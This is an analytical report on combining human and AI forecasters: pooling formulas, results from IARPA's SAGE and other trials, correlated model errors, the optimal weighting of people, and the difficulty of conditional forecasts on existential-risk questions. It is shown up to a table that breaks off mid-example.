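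Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. Fifty people forecast 10%, and an AI system forecasts 40%. If all fifty consult the system and move halfway towards its forecast, their average becomes 25%. If a formula instead pools their original forecasts with the system's and gives the system a fifth of the weight, the result is 16%. Consulting the system can spread its error to every forecaster, while pooling limits the error's influence to a weight the organiser has chosen. But unlike a formula, someone who talks to the system may notice that it has misread the question.

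### Two standards of success

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. "Augmentation" means people and AI together do better than people alone. "Synergy" means they do better than either alone. If people have an average Brier score of 0.16, an AI system scores 0.10 and the combination scores 0.12, there is augmentation but no synergy. An organisation that wanted only accuracy should then use the AI by itself. Augmentation is still worth measuring when law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision.

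For pooling, we can calculate when synergy is possible. Suppose the machine's errors average zero and have variance 1, the people's errors average zero and have a standard deviation s times as large, and the two sets of errors have correlation ρ. The simple average of the two forecasts has error variance

(1 + s² + 2ρs) / 4.

If the errors of people and machine have a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 and both are equally accurate (s = 1), an equal-weight average has 15% lower error variance than the machine alone. If people's errors are 30% larger (s = 1.3), the average has about 13% higher error variance than the machine alone. The best possible weighting would then give people about 10% of the weight and reduce the machine's error variance by only 1%.

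### IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The largest trial of a hybrid system took place before modern language models. IARPA started the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in 2017 to find out whether machines could improve on human crowds. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues tested one of the competing systems, SAGE, in the competition's second season, from April to November 2019 (*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, 2023).

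SAGE's machine forecasts came mainly from statistical models that extend a series of past numbers, such as oil prices or flu cases. The model most users saw, ARIMA, projects a series from its recent values and the model's recent errors. It could forecast only 177 of the 398 questions, because most of the others had no obvious data series.

The researchers randomly divided SAGE's 547 Mechanical Turk workers among three displays. One group saw charts of historical data, where available, and another also saw the ARIMA forecast. A third could change the model or its data range, but rarely did. The competition's evaluators ran a separate control group of 538 workers, who used a different platform with no charts or machine forecasts.

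SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.3398 for the best human-only method. That is a 9.8% improvement, which IARPA rounds to 10% on its *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page. Benjamin and colleagues call the gains "consistent, but modest".

The winning method used both kinds of combination. Some people saw machine forecasts, and a formula then pooled everyone's answers with the machine's. The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It counted the machine as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and as four on other questions. For example, if twenty average forecasters said 30% on a question with a data series and the machine's forecast was 50%, the pooled forecast would be about 36%. With only four people, it would be about 43%.

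### How much of SAGE's lead came from machines?

The 10% figure overstates the machines' contribution. The winning method used forecasts from both SAGE's users and the human-only control group, so it had about twice as many people as the control method it beat.

Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the scores to see where the lead came from. Applying SAGE's formula for combining human forecasts to the control group alone produced about 31% of the lead. Adding SAGE's own users brought this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts supplied the last 3%. The large gain from adding SAGE's users combines several effects, because they made the pool of forecasters larger, had charts and in many cases had seen machine forecasts.

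On the questions that the strongest machine model covered, crowds who could see machine forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than crowds who could not, and adding machine forecasts to the pool improved scores by 2–3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

Individual users gained less. The table shows their scores after the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty. Lower is better, and a quarter of each group's scores were better than the figure in the last column.

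| What people saw | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither charts nor forecasts (control) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and ARIMA forecasts | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The average SAGE user did no better than the average person in the control group, even with machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the forecasts helped only skilled people, who knew when to use them. That is plausible, but scores in the ARIMA group were also more spread out, which makes the best quarter look better and the worst quarter look worse even if the tool doesn't improve the average score.

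SAGE may have narrowly met the stricter standard of synergy. On 153 questions that the models could answer, the better models beat the average person but did slightly worse than the best combination of human forecasts. People and machines also tended to do badly on different questions (the correlation between their scores was only 0.3), so pooling their forecasts could help. The 2–3% improvement suggests that it helped a little.

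Machine forecasts helped more when there were fewer human forecasters. When the researchers deleted random users to imitate a crowd spread over many more questions, the pool that included machine forecasts lost less accuracy than the human-only pool. This would help an intelligence agency with thousands of questions more than an organisation that wants careful estimates of a few existential risks, which can put all its forecasters on each question.

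### Pooling in other fields

Elections and medicine provide stronger examples of successful pooling. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe a study of six US presidential elections in which combining polls, experts, statistical models and a betting market was more accurate than using any one alone. In another project, forecasters chose comparison classes from a database of clinical trials and estimated the chance that a vaccine or treatment would succeed. A statistical model that used their judgments beat a purely statistical one.

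In both fields, people can learn how much to trust each source from many similar past cases. Mellers and colleagues point out that geopolitics rarely has such cases, because nobody can observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war. They still expected algorithms to make human forecasts much more accurate. SAGE's results only weakly support that prediction, although its machines could not read the news or answer a forecaster's questions.

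### A chatbot for each forecaster

Language models offered a different kind of help, because a forecaster could ask for an estimate and the reasons for it, then argue with those reasons. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports an experiment that tested this. On 21 November 2023, 991 online participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a stock index, migrant arrivals by sea and the number of AI papers that researchers would post online.

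The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three chatbots:

- The first ran on GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster.
- The second ran on the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates.
- The control group's chatbot ran on an older, weaker model, with instructions not to forecast at all.

People with the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's. People with the deliberately poor assistant did about as well, with an error 28% lower. When the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one was less accurate on all six questions. For instance, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

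Much of this odd result comes from one question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many people seem to have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, which is far too low. The median answer from people with the poor assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and so closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers had not planned to exclude the question, so the 41% figure needs replication.

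Even the poor assistant helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most participants had little idea of the right order of magnitude, so even a bad estimate kept them from guessing wildly. The results on the commercial flights question fit this explanation. The poor assistant's forecast was 46% too high and the good one's was only 4% too low, but people with the poor assistant had the smaller average error. A superforecaster who already knows the right order of magnitude would gain much less from such help.

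The poor assistant did more damage to the group's combined forecast. The next table leaves out the Bitcoin question and compares the average person's error with the error of each group's median forecast:

| Assistant | Average person's error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Poor | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The poor assistant made the average person more accurate but almost doubled the median's error. Wild guesses have little effect on a median, so reducing them helped the group little, and taking the median could not correct a bias that the assistant had given to many people at once. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another study in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. An organisation that combines forecasts should therefore judge an assistant by its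 effect on the combined forecast.

The experiment can't show whether people with an assistant beat people without one, since the control group had a chatbot too. It also had no AI-only forecasts, so it can't test for synergy. GPT-4-Turbo is now three years old and had no internet access, so today's systems could help more, but they could also make the human contribution less useful.

### What happens when the AI is better?

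The broadest evidence on synergy comes from outside forecasting. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks such as sorting images. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

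Teams combining people and AI performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone at identifying birds from pictures, but worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

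If this pattern holds in forecasting, a team could lose its advantage because its AI improved. A forecaster who used to correct a weak model's mistakes might make a strong model's forecasts worse, even though she still forecasts better with the model than alone. The meta-analysis gives no clear prediction for cases where people and AI perform equally well, as the best of each now roughly do on short-run questions. Its experiments also predate current models, and few resembled a forecast about war or technology.

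People may do better if they can learn when to trust the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Human–AI combinations with this feedback tended to do slightly better than the better of the human or AI alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and those without it tended to do worse (by 0.17). Neither result was clearly different from zero.

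The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better partner alone. With explanations but no feedback, it scored 0.31 below. No experiment had randomly varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. But an explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who has seen how often such explanations are right. Nobody forecasting extinction by 2100 will get that feedback, so a persuasive explanation could make their forecasts worse.

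*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a recent review of the field in the journal *Decision Analysis*, is more optimistic than the meta-analysis. It concludes that hybrid systems often improve accuracy and that human judgment remains critical where data are sparse. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since a hybrid can outperform people alone without beating the best machine. The review also lists unsolved problems, including how far people should trust machines and how to handle errors that people and machines share.

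### Trials with newer models

Only a few small, recent trials have tested hybrid forecasting. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot that tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI on 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Students and local adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three but made individual forecasts.

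The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147. Four AI models working alone averaged 0.055, and the best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.046. Ming divides the 42 people with AI into three groups by how they used it. Their overall average was about 0.136, which is slightly better than that of people alone, though the difference could easily be luck. They did far worse than the AI alone, and most would have done better to copy the model's forecast. Results varied widely between users, however, and nine of them did about as well as the best models.

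In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (November 2026), Schumann, Bader and colleagues asked groups of four or five baseball fans to forecast games in chats of four and a half minutes. In half of the trials, an AI agent followed the conversation, searched the web for missing facts and posted them without being asked. It did not give its own prediction.

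When groups forecast who would win and by how much, the agent reduced their average error by 25% (p = 0.006). They picked the right winner 76% of the time with the agent and 60% without it. When groups forecast whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, the agent made no significant difference. They were right 41% of the time with it and 45% without it. Schumann and colleagues suspect that the fans knew too little about run totals to use the facts.

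This is the best recent evidence that AI can improve a human team's discussion, but it comes from one sport and a few weeks of games. Several groups forecast each game, so one upset could affect many of the results. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes the software. The study had no AI-only forecasts, and no group received a printed page of statistics, which might have helped as much as the agent in such a short chat. In a survey after the sessions, 77% of respondents thought their groups forecast better with the agent, but this is weak evidence because they had also used it for run totals, where it made no measurable difference.

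*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested a version of pooling in a tournament about the success of new ventures. It combined the best human's forecasts with those of the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's alone. However, the researchers identified the best model from the same results, so its score probably included some luck. An organisation choosing a model beforehand could not be sure of picking the best one, and pooling would look better against a typical model.

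The other study used prediction markets, in which the price combines the traders' views. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review whose first author uses a pseudonym, describes how 97 researchers traded on whether repeated experiments would confirm earlier findings. Some markets contained only people, some only AI traders and some both. The AI traders had learned from 402 earlier replications, far more relevant past cases than any forecaster of extinction could have. Only three of the six subjects had a human-only market, and each subject had five findings, so all three kinds of market can be compared on just 15 questions. The markets ran in April 2023, so their results provide little evidence about current AI.

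### Superforecasters plus AI

Good Judgment says it has "argued consistently that the answer is Superforecasters plus AI", but it does not support this with a scored trial, though its pool of superforecasters seems to make it well placed to run one. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's Warren Hatch writes that it is building its own AI-powered forecasting tools. He invites AI companies to compete against superforecasters on the same questions, with the same information and start time. This contest would show whether AI or superforecasters do better alone, but it would test the company's claim only if it included a team of superforecasters who used AI.

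According to Longterm Wiki, Good Judgment reports on its track-record page that superforecasters have consistently outperformed intelligence analysts, prediction markets and forecasters from the general public. These comparisons don't show whether adding a modern AI system would help or hurt the superforecasters.

The main trials leave large gaps, even for short-run questions:

| Trial | People | Better than people alone? | Better than the better of the two? |
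|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers | Yes, by about 10%, with help from a larger crowd | Perhaps slightly |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Online participants | Better than people with a weak chatbot | Not tested |
| Ming | Students and local adults | Barely, on average | No, on average |
| Schumann and colleagues | Baseball fans | Yes for winners, no for run totals | Not tested |

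None of these trials recruited superforecasters or Metaculus Pros, and no other published trial seems to have done so. In SAGE, machine forecasts seemed to help only the more skilled users, but Schoenegger and colleagues found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled people. They measured skill with only three short questions, which could not have identified anyone comparable to a superforecaster.

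*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that AI forecasters should be tested against both ordinary crowds and superforecasters. A proper test of a hybrid team would also need to include AI forecasts alone, and to score AI-assisted humans separately from pooled human and AI forecasts. Everyone would answer the same questions at the same time, and the human-only group would have to avoid language models, which is becoming hard to ensure. Even Metaculus' Pros use them, so their near-tie with the bots is in a sense a result for a hybrid team.

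Metaculus could easily test pooling, because it already has forecasts from Pros and bots on the same questions. Wilson reports how the two teams scored against each other, but no score for the average of their forecasts appears to be public.

No hybrid team appears to have been scored on a question about human extinction or a global catastrophe. The closest were probably some of SAGE's questions, on battle deaths, disease outbreaks and cybersecurity breaches. These all resolved within eight months and concerned events that happen often enough to tally.

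## Which AI systems and which people should a hybrid team include?

An organisation building a hybrid team should start with a few strong AI systems whose errors differ. It can then add people, even some less accurate than the AI, if their errors differ enough from the AI's. The evidence on choosing AI systems comes mostly from short-run forecasting, but some of the best evidence on adding people comes from other tasks, such as medical diagnosis.

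### How many AI systems?

An organisation can pick its bot team as FutureEval does, using a separate set of qualifying questions. Metaculus scored 198 of these in spring 2026. It ranks bots by total score, so a bot can't qualify by doing well on only a handful of questions. In the full spring tournament, one bot's average score was good enough for the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

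Teams of two to ten bots did better against the Pros than the top bot did alone. The four-bot team did best, but the differences among these small teams could easily be noise. Scores got worse beyond ten bots and levelled off at about fifty.

In the summer results, a large team of bots did much worse than a small team of the best ones. Wilson reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, almost a tie, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, which means that the full team typically gave the true outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did.

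Large bot teams do badly mainly because the extra members are weaker. More than a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus' own test bots. Nearly all of these used the same prompt, and many ran older models. A median of all the entrants' forecasts therefore gives that one prompt a lot of weight.

Running one good system several times is a cheaper way to get more forecasts. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested this on 400 past ForecastBench questions. Averaging five runs improved the score by 1.2 points on ForecastBench's 100-point index, and three runs gave most of that gain. Removing the system's web search lowered the score by 4.6 points, so an organisation should make sure its AI does good research before paying for repeat runs.

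The evidence is less clear on which features of a bot matter most. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covered 39 developers after the autumn 2025 season and concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses the most advanced models. In the spring 2026 survey, the choice of model had the strongest link with results, but no link remained significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. A cleaner comparison used eight pairs of Metaculus' own bots. The bots in each pair differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the one that reasoned more did better in every pair.

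### Similar models make similar errors

Adding models also helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. The six models picked the same result in 76% of matches.

| Method | Share of results right |
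|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 63.9% |
| Bookmaker's favourite | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of the six models | 65.4% |
| Best single model | 66.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a majority vote "adds nothing". That is slightly harsh, because nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best, and the vote got between one and two more matches right than the average model. But the vote did worse than the average model at predicting whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals (52.9% against 56.9%). All six models also predicted too few draws (between 8 and 14, when there were 27), and voting can't correct a bias that every model shares.

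One cause is that all six models read the same briefing and betting line before each match. They backed the bookmaker's favourite in 86–90% of matches. A second World Cup study, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), found that four AI agents had the same top pick in 92% of matches, and that their probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. A team of such agents would mostly reproduce the market price, and would cost more than looking it up.

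Models make similar errors even when they can't look anything up. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions without web search. Each pair of models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82 (average 0.77), and all three models overestimated how often events would happen. Spiro suggests this may be because the companies train on much the same internet text, use similar human feedback to shape the answers, and build on similar designs, but did not test these explanations.

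These models are now old, but newer ones may be no more varied. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster's error is her forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction. Spiro takes the human range from Mannes and colleagues, who worked largely with estimates of quantities, where this shared effect of chance usually matters less.

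Using several models still helps a little when their correlation is 0.77. Three such forecasts carry as much information as about 1.2 independent ones, and averaging them lowers the error variance by about 15%. At higher correlations, the benefit can almost disappear. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among three models' stock-trading calls, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the expected figure with independent errors was 64.9%.

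Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for majority votes. If each model is right with probability α, and a correlation of ρ links the hidden scores that determine their errors, the error rate of the vote can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, each model alone is wrong 20% of the time, and a vote of any number of them is still wrong about 16% of the time.

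*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test outside forecasting, found that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

### Choosing models that differ

Early work on AI crowds did not select models for variety. In the best-known result, from 2024, a "silicon crowd" of 12 models, each counted equally, matched the accuracy of about 900 people in a forecasting tournament.

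Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked instead which models an organisation should combine if it is limited to five forecasts per question. They work at Mantic, a company whose bot came fourth in the spring FutureEval tournament. They considered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model they had trained on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts, with at most three from any one model, on 113 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from 2025.

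The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers then measured how much the score fell when they excluded one model and rebuilt the best team from the rest. On their scale, always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Banned model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | About 0.6 |
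| GPT-5 | Less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Less than 0.1 |

Grok ranked third in individual accuracy but was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that losing either one made little difference.

These results are only suggestive, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they gave no confidence intervals. Grok was the hardest model to replace, but its lead of about one point over the next hardest could be luck. Still, at least one successful developer has acted on the same idea. Their bot, which took the last spot on FutureEval's spring team, combines several models and includes Grok specifically because its errors are less correlated with the others'.

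An organisation can probably choose varied bots without losing much accuracy. The confidence intervals of FutureEval's ten best spring bots overlapped so much that Metaculus could not clearly tell them apart. The top bots may also be similar, since the ten highest-placed developers who answered Metaculus's survey all used a GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. If a team's first four bots run on GPT-5.4, a fifth built on a different model may therefore be a better choice than one that ranks slightly higher but also runs on GPT-5.4.

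### When a less accurate person still helps

The same reasoning applies to adding a person. Suppose the AI's errors average zero and have standard deviation a, a person's errors average zero and have standard deviation h, and the two sets of errors have correlation ρ. If the person's forecast gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the error variance of the combined forecast is

(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)ρah.

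Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (a² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are always identical. The person therefore gets a positive weight only if ρ is below a/h. If her errors are typically 25% larger than the AI's (a = 1, h = 1.25), the correlation must be below 0.8. The table shows the error variance of the combined forecast, where the AI alone scores 1.00 and lower is better.

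| Correlation | Person's best weight | Error variance at best weight | Error variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the person should get a weight of about 0.29, and including her lowers the error variance by about 11%. At 0.9, the formula gives her a weight of −0.4, which moves the forecast away from hers. That would work only if the organiser knew the correlation very precisely, so in practice the organiser should leave her out.

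A group of people can deserve much more weight than one person. Suppose ten people each have h = 1.25 and a correlation of 0.5 with the AI and with one another. Their average forecast should get a weight of 0.62, and including it lowers the error variance by 23% compared with using the AI alone, even though each person is less accurate than the AI. But averaging people's forecasts doesn't remove the errors they share with the AI. If each person's correlation with the AI is 0.9 instead, the group should get no weight, however large.

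Luck in the outcomes raises the measured correlation between a person's errors and the AI's, but it does not affect the best weight, because it adds the same amount to a², h² and ρah, and these additions cancel. An organiser who measures a correlation of 0.75 should therefore compare it with a/h before rejecting that person.

The correlation is hard to measure. If an organiser observes a correlation of 0.7 on 30 resolved questions, the true value could plausibly be from 0.45 to 0.85. In the example above, that range includes values at which the person would help the team and values at which the team should leave them out. A small fixed weight is a reasonable compromise. Giving the person a weight of 0.15 would lower the error variance by 8% if the correlation is 0.5, and raise it by only 4% if it is 0.9.

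The case for including people is strongest when they are about as accurate as the AI, as the Pro team and the bot team were in both 2026 seasons. Then a/h is about 1, so averaging the two teams' forecasts should help at any correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the error variance would fall by 5%, which may not justify paying ten Pros.

An organiser should look for people with information or assumptions that the models lack. Someone who forms her view by asking a chatbot will probably share many of its errors. Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had influenced Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. The later forecasts date from early 2023, when few people relied on chatbots, and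 the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The study is therefore weak evidence that today's forecasters are independent of AI.

### Three ways of working with a model

How a person uses the AI may matter as much as how well she forecasts alone. Ming's Polymarket pilot, in which people with AI on average did barely better than people without it, found large differences between users. Ming recruited 108 adults with flyers and put 78 of them in the main study. After the sessions, she sorted the 42 people who had used AI into three groups according to how they had worked:

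| Pattern of use | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 0.104 |
| "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

The validators scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. The cyborgs did better than every model, though their lead over the four models' average score of 0.055 was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The market scored 0.035, slightly better than the cyborgs, although Ming writes that the cyborgs "matched or exceeded" it.

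According to Ming's notes, the cyborgs explored what might intervene or what the market might have missed, and left the parts of the question that depended on data to the model. They scored higher than the other AI users on questionnaires about intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing things from other people's perspectives. They also scored higher on reasoning tests, but by a smaller margin. Across everyone who used AI, general cognitive ability did not predict accuracy, and perspective-taking predicted it only modestly (a correlation of 0.32).

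These findings are too weak to justify hiring people based on a personality questionnaire. Two of the groups had only nine members, and Ming tested several traits, so one modest correlation could be luck. She also didn't assign people to a way of working, so telling a validator to argue with the model might not turn that person into a cyborg. The automators' scores are also puzzling, because people who copied a model should have scored about as well as it did, but they scored worse than the weakest of the four models (0.071).

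In a side experiment, another 30 people used a model that replied with questions and gave no answers. Nine (30%) worked like cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study, but users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10.

A trial on real questions would be a better way to choose people than a questionnaire. An organisation can ask candidates to forecast 20 or 30 short-run questions with the AI it plans to use, then compare their scores with the AI's own. This would reliably identify anyone who does as much harm as the validators, but separating good candidates from very good ones would take many more questions.

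### Keeping human judgments independent

An organiser can also stop people from relying too much or too little on the AI by not showing them its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each make a yes-or-no judgment without seeing the other's. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote of the AI and two people, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

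Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopies, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and whether defendants would be rearrested. Only the rearrest questions were forecasts, and none concerned world events. They simulated the tree by pairing people's earlier unaided judgments, so nobody has yet shown that it works as well with live participants.

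The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It succeeded mainly because people are reluctant to abandon their first answer. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person who could see its advice, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree independently agreed with the correct AI 71% of the time.

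The tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. If these differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage if the AI were right in fewer than about 53% of cases.

Beating people with AI advice is also not the same as beating the AI. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

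pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

The first term covers the cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With an AI that is 80% accurate, the tree is 83% accurate if each person is 70% accurate, but only 74% accurate if each person is 60% accurate. Each person must be right at least two-thirds of the time for the tree to do as well as this AI alone.

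Who the second person is matters a great deal. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, average performers gained 9.7 points over ordinary AI advice when the second person was a high performer, and lost 3.3 points when that person was a low performer. An organisation with only a few excellent forecasters could save them for disagreements.

Forecasters give probabilities, so an organiser would have to adapt the tree. The organiser could treat a large gap between the person's and the AI's forecasts, such as a threefold difference in odds, as a disagreement. A second person would then forecast independently, and the team would use the median of the three forecasts. This seems sensible, but the results from yes-or-no judgments don't show how well it would work for probabilities.

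Confidence-weighted pooling is another way to combine independent forecasts, giving more weight to more certain forecasters. Suppose an AI system forecasts 10% and estimates its error at about 5 percentage points, while a person forecasts 30% and estimates their error at about 10. If their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/5² and 1/10², or four to one, and the pooled forecast is 14%.

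The geometric mean of the odds automatically gives more weight to confident forecasts, those closer to 0% or 100%. If the AI forecasts 2% and the person forecasts 50%, the ordinary average is 26%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%.

Confidence weighting helps only if confident forecasters are more accurate, so an organiser should check each member's calibration before using confidence weights. On ForecastBench questions, Murphy found that combining five runs of the same AI system through their odds beat taking the median by 0.4 index points. The method's lead of 0.2 points over a simple average could have been luck. People and AI systems, however, may express confidence very differently, and an overconfident person would gain influence on the questions where she deserves less.

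## Can AI or hybrid teams be trusted on existential-risk questions?

AI forecasters roughly match the best humans on questions that resolve within months, but an organisation concerned with extinction needs to know what would happen if a law passed, whether a risk is 0.4% or 3%, and how quickly AI itself will improve. AI forecasters are either weaker or much harder to check on these questions, and adding people fixes only some of these problems. The main advantage of AI forecasters is that they are cheap enough to question far more thoroughly than any human panel.

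### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 if governments require companies to screen all DNA orders. Policymakers need these forecasts to compare their options. Organisers also need them to check whether a short-run indicator question is relevant to extinction.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question means.

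This simple mistake could badly distort forecasts on catastrophe questions. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a large nuclear war by 2050, and a 5% chance that such a war would cause extinction. The right answer to "How likely is extinction if the war happens?" is 5%. A system that instead gives the chance of both events happening will answer 0.1%, which is fifty times too low. If the condition were 90% likely, the same mistake would hardly matter.

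Researchers at the institute told Alexander that they expect this ability to improve gradually. They would not guess whether current systems are better or worse at it than an average smart person, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should allow a better comparison in early 2027. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

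The benchmark will need many questions, because researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, researchers will be able to score about 50 of 500 questions. They also can't observe both outcomes in a comparison, such as what happens if a government passes a law and what happens if it doesn't.

### Causal forecasts

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. In Alexander's example, the opposition wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then stay bad, so an opposition victory predicts a weak economy without causing it.

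The same problem would affect forecasts about a treaty to limit dangerous AI. In this invented example, governments are much more likely to sign after a serious warning sign:

| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance of a treaty | Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No warning sign | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall conditional forecast | | 24% | 7.0% | 2.9% |

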